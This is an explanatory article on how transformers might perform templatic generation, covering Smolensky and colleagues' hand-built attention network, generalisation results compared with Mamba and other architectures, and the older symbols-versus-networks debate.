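# How Transformers Might Fill Templates: Proposed Internal Mechanisms and Their Link to Out-of-Distribution Generalisation

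## The templatic generation task and the parts of a transformer

In the templatic generation task, a language model sees one question with its answer and must answer a second question by following the same pattern with new contents. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues introduced the task in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) to study how a neural network, which works only with numbers, can appear to operate on symbols, for example by finding a phrase and moving it as a whole to another place. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) and three other kinds of network on the task, and the transformers did better when the test patterns were longer than those in training. The paper also proposes in detail how a transformer might fill a template internally. This proposal comes from a network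 the team programmed by hand, so trained transformers may not work the same way.

For example, suppose the answer to "the program was translated by a compiler" is "translated ( a compiler, the program )". Most readers will then work out that the answer to "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" should be "chased ( a small black cat, my big dog )". They have noticed that "was" and "by" stay fixed while the phrases around them change, and that the answer puts those phrases in a new order.

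Smolensky and colleagues work mostly with a simpler case, which they call Swap. Its prompt is a single string made up of a worked example, `Q B C V D E A D E V B C`, followed directly by a new question, `Q F G V J K L A`. The correct continuation is `J K L V F G`. The example and the completed question both follow the template `Q x V y A y V x`, in which x and y stand for strings that change from case to case.

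The part of the prompt before the second `Q` is the example, and the rest is the cue. Each has a question region, which starts at `Q`, and an answer region, which starts at `A`. The cue's answer region contains only `A` until the model begins to generate text.

| Region | Symbols | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Example, question | `Q B C V D E` | x = B C, y = D E |
| Example, answer | `A D E V B C` | y, then V, then x |
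| Cue, question | `Q F G V J K L` | x = F G, y = J K L |
| Cue, answer | `A` … | the model must write y, V, x |

The symbols Q, V and A are delimiters, which stay the same across the prompt and mark boundaries. The open places x and y are slots, which the paper calls "constituents". A "field" is either a slot or a delimiter. Slot y holds two symbols in the example and three in the cue, so a model cannot solve the task with a fixed rule such as "copy the fifth and sixth symbols first".

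### Why one example is enough

The rules of the task ensure that a single example determines the answer. Every region alternates between delimiters and slots and begins with a delimiter. A delimiter keeps its value throughout the prompt. A slot's contents must change between the example and the cue, but within each they are the same in the question and the answer. No symbol occurs twice in one region. The answer uses slots from the question, in any order, and may leave some out.

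In Swap, the two question regions share only the symbols Q and V. V must therefore be a delimiter, because a slot's contents would have changed. The symbols between Q and V fill slot x, and those after V fill slot y, which gives the readings in the table. In the example's answer, D E comes before V and B C comes after it, so the order is y, V, x. Putting the cue's contents in that order gives J K L V F G.

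Without the rules, the task could be ambiguous. If two slots could be adjacent, an example question `Q B C D E` and a cue question `Q F G J K L` would not determine where the first slot ends in the cue question. If symbols could repeat within a region, the example `Q B V B A B` would not determine whether the answer copies the slot before V or the one after it. And if a slot could keep its contents, V itself might be a slot that happened to hold the same letter twice.

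The rule for the answer has a compact form. Number the slots of the question, and number the slots of the answer separately. The example fixes a function φ that takes each answer slot k to the question slot φ(k) with the same contents. For Swap, φ(1) = 2 and φ(2) = 1. Write $u_j$ for the contents of slot j in the cue's question; then answer slot k must contain

$$u'_k = u_{\varphi(k)}.$$

The answer omits any question slot that is never a value of φ. It can also contain delimiters that the question lacks, such as "was" and "by" when "x V y" becomes "y was V by x". The model has to take these delimiters from the example's answer.

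Smolensky and colleagues describe the ban on repeated symbols as a provisional simplification that makes matching strings easier. But a template for dividing one fraction by another would naturally use the same brackets and division sign several times, so they had to write `(` in one place and `((` in another to avoid repeating a symbol.

### Why the symbols mean nothing

In the dataset, the symbols inside slots are random pairs of lower-case letters, and the delimiters are punctuation marks and other special characters. One training prompt has the example question `Q oy xf kq be '? jp` with the answer `A jp = .`, followed by the cue question `Q jf ty zu np '? cx`. The correct continuation is `cx = .`, because the template drops the first slot, keeps the second and adds an equals sign and a full stop.

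The task uses gibberish because language models have learned a great deal of English. If a prompt gives "x x" as the answer to "twice x" and the new question is "twice a", a model that writes "a a" may be using the pattern or the English meaning of "twice". A model that uses only the pattern should give the same continuation when "twice" is replaced by "thrice", despite its English meaning, or by the meaningless "GBq3". (This example is informal, since the actual task does not let a slot appear twice in an answer.) Meaning may have helped GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which got 88 of 100 prompts right when English words filled the slots and 75 of 100 when letter pairs did, although the gap could come as much from the words' familiarity.

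### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, the units of text in its vocabulary. Here one can think of each letter pair or delimiter character as a token. Each token type has its own embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts. The network places each token's embedding at the token's position in the sequence, along with information about that position.

From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to this sum rather than replacing it, later layers can still use what earlier layers added, such as information that a symbol belongs to slot x. The small GPT-style transformers that Smolensky and colleagues trained had six layers and residual-stream vectors of 512 numbers.

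A standard layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Call the position that receives information N, and let $x_N$ be its residual-stream vector. An attention head multiplies the vectors by three learned matrices, which are the same at every position:

$$q_N = W_Q x_N, \qquad k_n = W_K x_n, \qquad v_n = W_V x_n.$$

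These are the query at the receiving position and the key and value at each possible source position n. The head compares the query with every key by a dot product, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{Nn} = \frac{\exp(q_N \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_N \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_N = \sum_n a_{Nn} v_n.$$

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In a GPT-style model, the sums run only over position N and the positions before it. A final learned matrix maps $o_N$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. A layer may contain several heads that do this in parallel, though the small models just mentioned had one per layer.

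As a toy example, suppose the source positions hold the symbols F, V and J, and only F belongs to slot x. Let the first number in a key mean "in slot x" and the second "anywhere else", so the keys are (1, 0) for F and (0, 1) for both V and J. The receiving position has to retrieve the contents of slot x, and its query is (3, 0). The dot products are 3, 0 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives about 2.12, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 8.34, 1 and 1, and the weights are about 0.81, 0.10 and 0.10. If each value vector encodes its position's symbol, the receiving position gets mostly F, with a little V and J. Doubling the query to (6, 0) raises the weight on F to 0.97, so a trained network can make attention nearly all-or-nothing by using larger numbers.

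In this example, the match depends on the key, and the copied material comes from the value. The head finds F by its place in the template, so it would have copied any other symbol in that place. The hand-built network uses this separation of key and value. It works only if an earlier layer has already marked F as belonging to slot x, and most of the difficulty is in producing such marks from a raw string.

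The MLP, by contrast, works on each position alone, so it can combine or transform features already there but cannot bring in information from other positions. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the residual stream. The hand-built network has no MLPs because the task requires only moving symbols, not changing one into another.

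After the top layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For Swap, J should score highest at the final `A`. The chosen token joins the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

### Learning from the prompt, and three ways to leave the training data

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. A small transformer trained on templatic generation learns in its weights how templates work in general. It must then infer each prompt's particular template in context, from one example.

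That leaves open how well the model generalises. The standard training set contains about 280,000 prompts, whose templates have one, two or four slots, with one, two or four symbols in each slot. To test the model outside this range, Smolensky and colleagues built out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets, each of which differs from the training data in one controlled respect.

The first change is longer slots. The number of slots stays at one, two or four, but every slot holds 3, 5, 7 or 10 symbols. Three is a new length within the training range, so only the sets with five or more symbols per slot go beyond it. The template is no more complicated than before, but the model has to copy for longer while keeping track of its position.

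Another group of tests has more slots, again 3, 5, 7 or 10, with familiar lengths. This is intuitively harder because there are more boundaries to find and a longer order to reproduce, and a mistake about one delimiter can spoil everything that follows.

The remaining test keeps lengths and numbers of slots as in training but replaces the lower-case pairs with new symbols, which are pairs of capital letters. Training includes "echo" prompts, in which the question is a single capital pair such as `ZW` and the answer repeats it, so the model has some exposure to each symbol, but never inside a template with several fields. A procedure that treats slot contents as interchangeable should work equally well with the new symbols.

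### The older dispute about symbols and networks

The task matters because of a debate that predates transformers. In the 1980s, connectionists proposed networks of simple units as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that thought is systematic. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learns a language from a phrase book can easily have such gaps, since one can learn any phrase in the book without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that mental representations have parts, and that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. They argued that connectionist models had no such structure at the level of thought. They did not deny that a network could run a symbol system, but they held that the symbol system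 would then be the theory of the mind and the network a detail of how the brain implements it.

Gary Marcus made a narrower, more testable complaint in *The algebraic mind* (2001). The chapter *Relations between Variables* describes a network trained to copy four-digit strings of zeros and ones that all end in 0. People who see such data and then get 1111 answer 1111, but the network generally answered 1110. This happens because back-propagation, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, changes a connection from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. If the unit is always at zero in training, its connections to the next layer don't change. Success on the other digits doesn't carry over, because each output unit's incoming weights are adjusted using only that unit's error. Similarly, a network trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" did not continue "a blicket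 is a" with "blicket".

Marcus contrasted this with experiments in which seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga" and afterwards reacted differently to entirely new syllables depending on whether they fitted the pattern. With the right weights, his copying network can represent a rule, since it has essentially the wiring of a copy circuit on a chip. He claimed only that networks of this kind, trained in this way, will not learn those weights from limited data.

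The new-symbols test is similar to his blicket test. Part of his argument does not apply to transformers, because attention uses the same matrices at every position, so a transformer does not need to learn copying separately for each position in the string. But it still has a separate embedding for each symbol, and training must set each one.

Connectionists have answered that the critics overrate human beings. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, an essay from 2026, argues that people learn formal symbol manipulation with effort, rely on written notation to do it, and may follow a newly taught systematic pattern only 70 to 90 percent of the time. It cites the recent success of language models in mathematics as support. Google DeepMind's 2024 system for the International Mathematical Olympiad reasoned in a formal language and reached silver-medal level, and a system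 that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold the year after. On this view, a network can behave more or less symbolically without containing a symbol system. Smolensky and colleagues, by contrast, would see the discovery of their proposed mechanisms in trained models as vindicating symbolic theory, with the symbols realised in a network that learned them from data.

Good scores on templates are consistent with both views, which is why the internal mechanism matters. Marcus listed what a system needs to generalise freely: it must distinguish variables from their instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply operations to any instance, and extract such relations from training examples. The hand-built network meets the first four requirements by design. It meets the fifth only in the sense that it extracts a template from the example in the prompt,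 using a procedure that people wrote. Smolensky and colleagues state that their construction concerns what a transformer can compute, not what it will learn.

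## How far transformers generalise beyond their training on this task

To find out what networks learn from templates, Smolensky and colleagues trained six networks from scratch on prompts that each contained one worked example. Three were transformers. The encoder-decoder model reads the prompt with one stack of layers and writes the answer with another. The GPT-style model does both with a single stack, and the third transformer is a copy of it without the MLPs. The other three networks were a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM with an added attention mechanism, and Mamba. The CNN computes each position's vector from a window of neighbouring positions. The LSTM, an older type of network, reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Mamba, a newer design, also reads in order and compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size.

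All six networks used vectors of 512 numbers and the same learning rate. They trained for 120,000 steps on the standard set of about 280,000 prompts. The two GPT-style models and Mamba processed 256 prompts per step, or roughly 110 passes through the training set. The other networks processed 128 per step, or roughly 55 passes. Each transformer layer had one attention head.

In the table, "familiar sizes" means new prompts with the same numbers and lengths of slots as in training. The last three columns show results on the out-of-distribution tests, and each score is the average of three runs.

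| Network | Layers | Training prompts | Familiar sizes | Seven-symbol slots | Seven slots | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder transformer | 3 + 3 | 0.9838 | 0.8568 | 0.6344 | 0.1828 | 0.0052 |
| GPT-style transformer | 6 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.6908 | 0.2247 | 0.0074 |
| GPT-style, attention only | 6 | 0.9992 | 0.9989 | 0.7118 | 0.3346 | 0.0070 |
| CNN | 3 + 3 | 0.6284 | 0.4766 | 0.0062 | 0.0025 | 0.0000 |
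| LSTM with attention | 3 + 3 | 0.6995 | 0.6432 | 0.0000 | 0.0069 | 0.0000 |
| Mamba | 18 | 0.9980 | 0.9136 | 0.0000 | 0.0739 | 0.0137 |

These scores are from the 2024 version of the paper. The online appendices that Smolensky and colleagues published with the journal version in November 2025 list the same layers, heads, training steps and batch sizes, and again report averages of three runs.

When slots held seven symbols, the transformers got 63 to 71 percent of prompts right and no other network reached 1 percent. When templates had seven slots, the transformers got 18 to 33 percent right and Mamba got 7 percent. Every network failed on new symbols, probably because training had taught them little about how those symbols behave inside a template. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that what the networks learned is tied to particular symbols. They also take the transformers' lead on the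 other two tests to be consistent with internal mechanisms that help with templates, though the experiment measured only outputs.

### What the contrast with Mamba supports

The CNN and the LSTM did not master even the training prompts, so their failures on harder ones are weak evidence about generalisation. A network that solves 64 percent of familiar prompts may be solving only the short ones. Mamba is a more informative comparison because it beat the encoder-decoder transformer on familiar sizes, 0.91 to 0.86. Yet it solved none of the prompts with seven-symbol slots, while the transformer solved 63 percent. Better performance on familiar sizes therefore can't explain the transformers' lead.

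Smolensky and colleagues don't report the spread across the three runs, but this gap is too large for that to matter much, since an average of 0.0000 means that all three Mamba runs scored at or very near zero. The gap on seven slots is less certain, because the encoder-decoder transformer's average of 0.18 could come from three similar runs, or from one run at 0.4 and two near Mamba's level.

Longer prompts alone also can't explain Mamba's score of zero, because the test includes prompts with a single slot of seven symbols, which are shorter than training prompts with four slots of four symbols. Mamba may have learned to stop copying after the fourth symbol, since no training slot was longer than that. If it always did so, it would get every one of these prompts wrong. Another possible explanation is that Mamba, as a recurrent network, has to copy from a compressed memory. The scores alone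 don't distinguish between these explanations.

The networks also differed in ways unrelated to attention. Mamba had 18 layers, while the GPT-style models had six. All were trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, which may have suited some designs better than others, and none used dropout or weight decay, two common ways to reduce memorisation of training data. The experiment therefore shows that these transformers generalised better than this Mamba model, but it is weaker evidence about the two architectures in general.

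The advantage can disappear on other tasks, such as state tracking. State tracking means updating a record with each new input, as when someone follows a ball under one of three cups through a series of swaps. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) cites a growing literature in which transformers fail at state tracking outside their training distribution, for example on longer sequences. Ebrahimi and colleagues also note that a transformer can draw on every earlier input and output at each step, whereas a recurrent network has only its current hidden state. Template filling favours the transformer because the prompt contains everything the answer needs, and the network only has to attend to the right part of it.

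### Longer slots also mean longer prompts

A common way to encode token positions in a transformer is to learn a separate vector for each one. Training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the end of the longest training prompt. The published settings don't include the position-encoding method, so a transformer could be failing on long prompts because the positions are unfamiliar, rather than because it can't handle the template.

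The largest training questions have four slots of four symbols, or 16 slot symbols in all. Questions in the seven-symbol test have 7, 14 or 28, depending on whether they have one, two or four slots. If these three kinds were equally common, a network that solved every prompt with one or two slots and none with four would score 0.67, in the middle of the transformers' range of 0.63 to 0.71. The scores therefore fit either a network that handles longer slots perfectly until the prompt has more slot symbols than any training question, and then fails completely, or one that makes occasional mistakes at every size. Separate scores for one, two and four slots would show which is closer to the truth.

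The seven-slot test has a similar problem. If slots of one, two and four symbols are equally common, its questions average about 16 slot symbols, as many as the largest training questions have. They also have more delimiters than any training question, so many are probably longer than anything in training.

### How accurate is 33 percent?

The seven-slot scores look very low partly because one mistake spoils the whole answer. Suppose that the answer uses all seven slots, that the network gets each one right with the same probability p, that its errors are independent, and that it makes no mistakes with delimiters. For the attention-only transformer,

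$$p^7 = 0.3346, \qquad p = 0.3346^{1/7} \approx 0.855.$$

So it could be getting about 85 or 86 slots in every 100 right. The same calculation gives 81 for the full GPT-style transformer, 78 for the encoder-decoder transformer and 69 for Mamba. These estimates are much closer together than the networks' overall scores.

The assumptions behind the estimate of 0.855 per slot probably make it too high. A misread delimiter can disturb several slots at once, so errors probably cluster. If they do, the true figure is lower, and it falls to 0.33 in the extreme case where one mistake ruins all seven slots. Answers may also leave slots out, and an answer with four slots would need only 0.76 per slot to reach the same overall score.

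Even the generous figure is far below the network's accuracy on familiar templates. The attention-only transformer got 99.89 percent of familiar-size prompts right. If all its errors came from four-slot prompts, and these made up a third of the total, it filled about 99.9 percent of their slots correctly. At that rate, it would get more than 99 percent of seven-slot answers right. Its actual score was 33 percent. Small errors adding up over a longer answer can't explain a score that low, so something about the larger templates makes each slot harder.

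### The transformer without MLPs

The attention-only transformer scored best on both structural tests. Removing the MLPs raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.71 on seven-symbol slots and from 0.22 to 0.33 on seven slots. Accuracy on familiar sizes hardly changed, so the MLPs were not necessary for learning the task, and the hand-built network has none either.

Adhikari (2026) reports a similar success with indirect object identification in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. In this task, a model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here Mary. A model with one layer, two attention heads and no MLPs reached perfect accuracy on a symbolic version of the task. Both results show that attention alone can be enough for some kinds of symbol handling.

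MLPs might actively hurt generalisation by learning combinations of features that are reliable for up to four slots but misleading for seven. But removing them also makes the network smaller, since they hold about a third of the weights in the full model's layers, going by the published settings. A fair test would compare the attention-only model with a full model of equal size. It would also report the individual runs, because a difference of 0.02 or even 0.11 between two averages of three runs could be partly luck.

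### Language models in 2024

Smolensky and colleagues also tested twelve ready-made language models on the task in September and October 2024. They gave each model 100 standard prompts and an instruction to complete the pattern once and output only the answer. GPT-4 scored highest at 0.75, followed by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 0.60 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.57. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 0.48, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.05.

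The ranking doesn't follow general ability very well. OpenAI's o1-preview, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, scored only 0.18, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below the older Claude 3 Opus. Some models may have picked up the pattern but got the exact punctuation or the required format wrong. All twelve models are now at least two years old, so these scores from late 2024 are no guide to current models.

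Further tests on GPT-4 varied the number and length of slots.

| Value varied | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots per template | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Symbols per slot | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Like the small transformers, GPT-4 seems to handle long slots far better than many slots. However, these two rows also differ in whether slot lengths vary within a prompt. Every slot in a prompt has the same length in the tests of longer slots, while the tests with more slots mix lengths of one, two and four symbols.

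Mixing slot lengths appears to matter a great deal. GPT-4 scored 0.75 on the standard test, which has one, two or four slots of mixed short lengths, and 1.00 with the same numbers of slots but exactly three symbols in each. A gap of 25 prompts in 100 is too large for chance, and the longer slots are very unlikely to have made the task easier. Uniform length is the most obvious remaining difference.

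Uniform slot length also allows a shortcut. If every slot has seven symbols in both the example and the cue, the two questions have the same layout. A network can then find where each symbol of the example's answer appears in the example's question, and copy the symbol at the same position in the cue's question. It gets the right contents in the right order without working out where slots begin and end.

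GPT-4 did worse when the examples and the cue had different layouts. With five worked examples instead of one, it scored 0.95 on standard prompts. The score fell to 0.71 when the examples had seven-symbol slots and the cue had slots of one, two or four symbols. In the opposite case, with short slots in the examples and seven-symbol slots in the cue, it scored 0.84, though that test used English words instead of letter pairs.

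The small transformers could have used the shortcut on the seven-symbol test too, and perhaps in training. In the ordinary training prompt shown earlier, whose example question is `oy xf kq be '? jp`, the two slots are four symbols and one symbol long, and the slots in the cue have the same lengths. One prompt isn't enough to tell whether the whole dataset follows this pattern. But a test with seven-symbol slots in the cue and shorter ones in the example would better show whether a network has found the slots.

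GPT-4's accuracy also rose with extra examples, from 0.75 with one to 0.86 with three and 0.96 with four, then fell to 0.92 with ten. One example always determines the answer, so a model that reliably inferred the template from it would not improve with more. Adding a formal grammar of the task to the instructions raised the one-example score only to 0.80, and replacing the lower-case pairs with capital pairs reduced it to 0.54.

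### What the training set covers

The choice of training prompts may explain part of the pattern in the transformers' scores. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this influence with a different task in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small GPT-style transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to six-letter strings, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. They then tested the transformers on sequences absent from training.

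Some networks trained only on final outputs seemed to do this well. But different sequences of functions can have the same overall effect. For many strings, shifting every letter forward in the alphabet and then sorting gives the same result as sorting first and then shifting. When Pruthi and colleagues made sure no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, these networks' accuracy dropped to near zero. The networks had mostly been reusing overall mappings they had already learned.

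Accuracy also fell steadily as the functions appeared in less familiar positions or next to less familiar neighbours. Pruthi and colleagues measured the change in positions by

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_i)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_i)\big),$$

where k is the number of functions in a sequence and $T_i$ is the function in place i. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the test and training distributions are the same. It grows as the test relies more on cases that were rare in training, and it becomes infinite if the test includes a case that never occurred there. This problem also affected networks trained to write out every intermediate result.

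Templates raise both issues. An answer to a four-slot question can use one slot in 4 ways, two in 12, three in 24 and all four in 24, which makes 64 possible orderings. Two-slot questions allow four orderings and one-slot questions allow one, so the whole training range contains only 69. If the training set divides fairly evenly among them, each four-slot ordering appears more than a thousand times, with different symbols and delimiters.

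A network could therefore score near-perfectly on familiar sizes by learning 69 separate patterns, without having a general procedure for reordering slots. The seven-symbol test uses the same 69 orderings, which may be another reason the transformers did better on it than on the seven-slot test.

Seven slots allow 13,699 orderings, but the training set contains no seven-slot templates. It never includes a fifth, sixth or seventh slot, so a measure like $D_{\text{pos}}$, applied to slot numbers, would be infinite. More prompts from the same ranges would not add these slots. Smolensky and colleagues built a training set ten times as large, but it also stops at four slots. Adding templates with five and six slots, then testing again on seven, would show how much of the drop comes from poor coverage.

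All six networks trained on the same prompts, so training coverage can't by itself explain why the transformers beat Mamba. No network could have memorised a seven-slot template, so the transformers' scores of 18 to 33 percent on the seven-slot test are some evidence of a procedure that extends beyond the training patterns. Correct answers that rearrange all seven slots would be stronger evidence than those that use only the first two, which are close to what the networks had practised.

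## How an attention layer can carry out a symbolic rule

All the mechanisms that Smolensky and colleagues propose for filling templates depend on an attention head's ability to carry out a rule of the form "if these variables match, write this value". Computer scientists call such a rule a production, and a production system is a list of productions that act on a shared workspace. The logician Emil Post published an early production system in 1943. Psychologists later used production systems to build general models of human thought, such as ACT-R and Soar.

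Smolensky and colleagues restrict productions to simple patterns, whereas those in the psychological models can search for complicated ones. A condition can only check whether a variable has a particular value, or whether two variables have the same value or different ones. An action can only write values into variables. Each production is therefore simple enough for one attention layer to carry out exactly. More complex operations, such as moving a whole phrase, require many productions acting in sequence.

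### State variables

The residual stream is the workspace. At each position, its vector holds a set of state variables, each in a separate part. One variable holds the symbol and another the position number. Others describe the symbol's place in the template: its region, its field, whether that field is a slot or a delimiter, and whether the symbol comes first in that field. The vector also holds copies of the previous position's variables, as well as flags, such as one for whether the network is analysing the prompt or writing the answer.

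For the end of the cue's question in Swap, `V J K L`, some of the variables should finally look like this:

| Variable | V | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Region | cue, question | cue, question | cue, question | cue, question |
| Field | V | y | y | y |
| First in its field? | yes | yes | no | no |

The three symbols in the phrase J K L form a unit only because their field variables have the same value, so a rule that refers to "field y" applies to all three. No single vector stands for the phrase. The next section covers how the network works out these values from a raw string.

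### One production in numbers

As before, N is the position that receives information and n is a position that might supply it. Write s for a position's symbol and f for its field. One of the simplest productions in the program is then:

- Condition: s[n] == s[N]
- Action: f[N] := f[n]

If two positions hold the same symbol, the receiving position copies the other's field. The layer applies this rule at all positions at the same time and searches for each position's source separately.

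For the three-symbol string `B D B`, the program starts by giving each position its own number as a provisional field, so the fields are 1, 2 and 3. Two numbers are enough to encode the symbol and three to encode the field. Each block of numbers is called a register and uses a one-hot code, with a 1 marking the current value and 0 everywhere else.

| Position | Symbol | Field | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
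| 1 | B | 1 | (1, 0; 1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | D | 2 | (0, 1; 0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | B | 3 | (1, 0; 0, 0, 1) |

The condition compares symbols, so the query and key matrices keep the symbol register and erase the field register. The action copies a field, so the value matrix does the reverse:

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I_2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

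Here $I_2$ and $I_3$ are identity matrices, which copy a register unchanged. The query at position 3 is (1, 0; 0, 0, 0). The keys at positions 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0; 0, 0, 0), (0, 1; 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0; 0, 0, 0), so the dot products are 1, 0 and 1.

The hand-built network, the Discrete-Attention-only Transformer or DAT, accepts a source position only if it passes a test for a perfect match:

$$\frac{q_N \cdot k_n}{\lVert q_N \rVert^2} = 1.$$

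With one-hot registers, the squared length of the query is the number of variables it specifies, and the dot product is the number of those variables that the key matches. The query here specifies one variable, and the keys at positions 1 and 3 both match it, so both positions pass. When several positions pass, the DAT normally selects the leftmost, which here is position 1. The value vector at position 1 is (0, 0; 1, 0, 0), meaning "field 1".

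The last step replaces the old field. The DAT doubles the value vector and adds it to the vector at position 3:

$$(1, 0;\; 0, 0, 1) + 2\,(0, 0;\; 1, 0, 0) = (1, 0;\; 2, 0, 1).$$

It then sets the largest number in each register to 1 and the others to 0, which gives (1, 0; 1, 0, 0). Position 3 still holds the symbol B, but its field has changed from 3 to 1. The doubling makes the new value larger than the old one, and any factor above 1 would work. A register keeps its contents if the value vector is zero there.

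The other two positions don't change. Position 2 matches only itself. Position 1 matches itself and position 3, but it keeps its own field because of the preference for the leftmost match. Without that preference, positions 1 and 3, which both hold B, could swap fields.

### Several conditions at once

In the full program, this rule has five conditions: the symbols must match, the source must be in the example's question, the receiver must be in the example's answer, the receiver must not yet have a type, and the network must still be analysing the prompt. The query therefore uses five registers and has a squared length of 5. A source that satisfies only four conditions scores 4/5 and fails the test, so requiring a perfect match works as a logical "and".

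Some of these conditions involve only one of the two positions. For the condition that the source is in the example's question, every query contains the constant "example, question" and every key contains its own position's region. For the condition that the receiver is in the example's answer, every key contains the constant for that region and the query contains the receiver's own region. If the receiver is in the wrong region, no key matches and nothing at that position changes.

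A "not equal" condition uses a register with a 0 at the forbidden value and a 1 everywhere else. If such a register is part of the query, it adds many ones to the squared length but represents only one condition, so the formula for a perfect match must divide by the number of conditions rather than the squared length. Smolensky and colleagues note the same adjustment for conditions that accept any value from a list.

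### Variables without neurons of their own

The DAT gives each variable a separate register, so a person can read its state directly. Training is unlikely to separate variables so cleanly. The simulator's default settings provide 41 registers of 96 numbers, or 3,936 numbers per position, while the trained transformers had 512 per position. There are 676 pairs of lower-case letters, so a one-hot register for the symbol alone would need 676 numbers, more than the trained models' whole residual stream.

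The same scheme can work when every variable is spread over all the neurons. Smolensky's earlier work on tensor product representations, from the late 1980s, provides a way to do this. It treats each variable as a role and its current value as the filler of that role. Both have vectors, $r_i$ for the role and $f_i$ for the filler, and the complete state is

$$T = \sum_i r_i \otimes f_i.$$

The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. Adding the grids puts all the variables in the same set of neurons.

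To recover one filler, the network needs a vector $r_i^+$ whose dot product is 1 with $r_i$ and 0 with every other role. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Multiplying by $r_i^+$ removes everything except the filler of role i:

$$r_i^+ T = \sum_j (r_i^+ \cdot r_j)\, f_j = f_i.$$

This operation is called unbinding. Suppose that the role "symbol" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the role "field" has (−0.8, 0.6). Let the symbol B be (0.6, 0.8) and field y be (0.8, −0.6). The state "symbol B, field y" is then

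$$T = \begin{pmatrix} -0.28 & 0.96 \\ 0.96 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every number in this grid depends on both variables. But the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so each also serves as its own unbinding vector. Adding 0.6 times the first row to 0.8 times the second gives (0.6, 0.8), which is B. Adding −0.8 times the first row to 0.6 times the second gives (0.8, −0.6), which is y.

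Matching still works under two conditions: the role vectors must be at right angles with length 1, as here, and the filler vectors must also have length 1. The dot product of a query and a key is then the sum of the cosines between their fillers, one for each variable. A cosine reaches 1 only when the fillers are identical, so the total equals the number of variables only for a perfect match. The online appendices that Smolensky and colleagues published with the journal version also show how to write the new value f into role r:

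$$T \mapsto T + r \otimes \left(f - r^{+}T\right).$$

This adds the new filler and subtracts the old one. The subtraction would be awkward to implement in an ordinary transformer, because an attention head fetches the new filler from position n, but the old filler is at position N. Removing it would take a second head or an MLP, whose output would also have to depend on whether the rule applied. It would be simpler to write the new value into an unused part of the residual stream and have later layers read it instead of the old one. A trained network may therefore hold several successive versions of a label, whereas the DAT holds only the latest.

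A trained model could be doing much the same computation as the DAT even if no single neuron corresponds to a region or a field, so researchers looking for these mechanisms should not examine only individual neurons.

### From rules to weights

The programmer writes productions in a language called PSL, and two compilers turn them into a working network. The first compiler translates each production into three instructions in an intermediate language, QKVL, which is still symbolic. These instructions list the variables that the query, key and value should contain. For the rule in the example, they amount to "query: the symbol; key: the symbol; value: the field".

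The second compiler turns these instructions into numbers. An instruction to copy one variable into another becomes an identity matrix in the appropriate block of the weights. A constant becomes part of a bias vector, which the layer adds at every position. Moving to the next or previous position number becomes a matrix that shifts a one-hot code by one place. Each production gets one layer with one head. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues call the network "100% mechanistically-explainable" because people chose every weight for a known purpose.

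Researchers had compiled programs into transformers before. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the language RASP in 2021, and Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr, a compiler for part of it, in 2023. RASP operates on whole sequences. Reversing a string, for instance, takes two attention layers. The program calculates the mirror image of each position, marks which pairs of positions correspond, and fetches each symbol from its matching position.

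Smolensky and colleagues identify two main differences between Tracr and PSL. Tracr gives every intermediate result its own part of the residual stream, whereas a PSL variable is a lasting property of a position that later rules can overwrite. A PSL rule can also test many variables at once, while Tracr can't compile programs that combine several such comparisons into one attention pattern.

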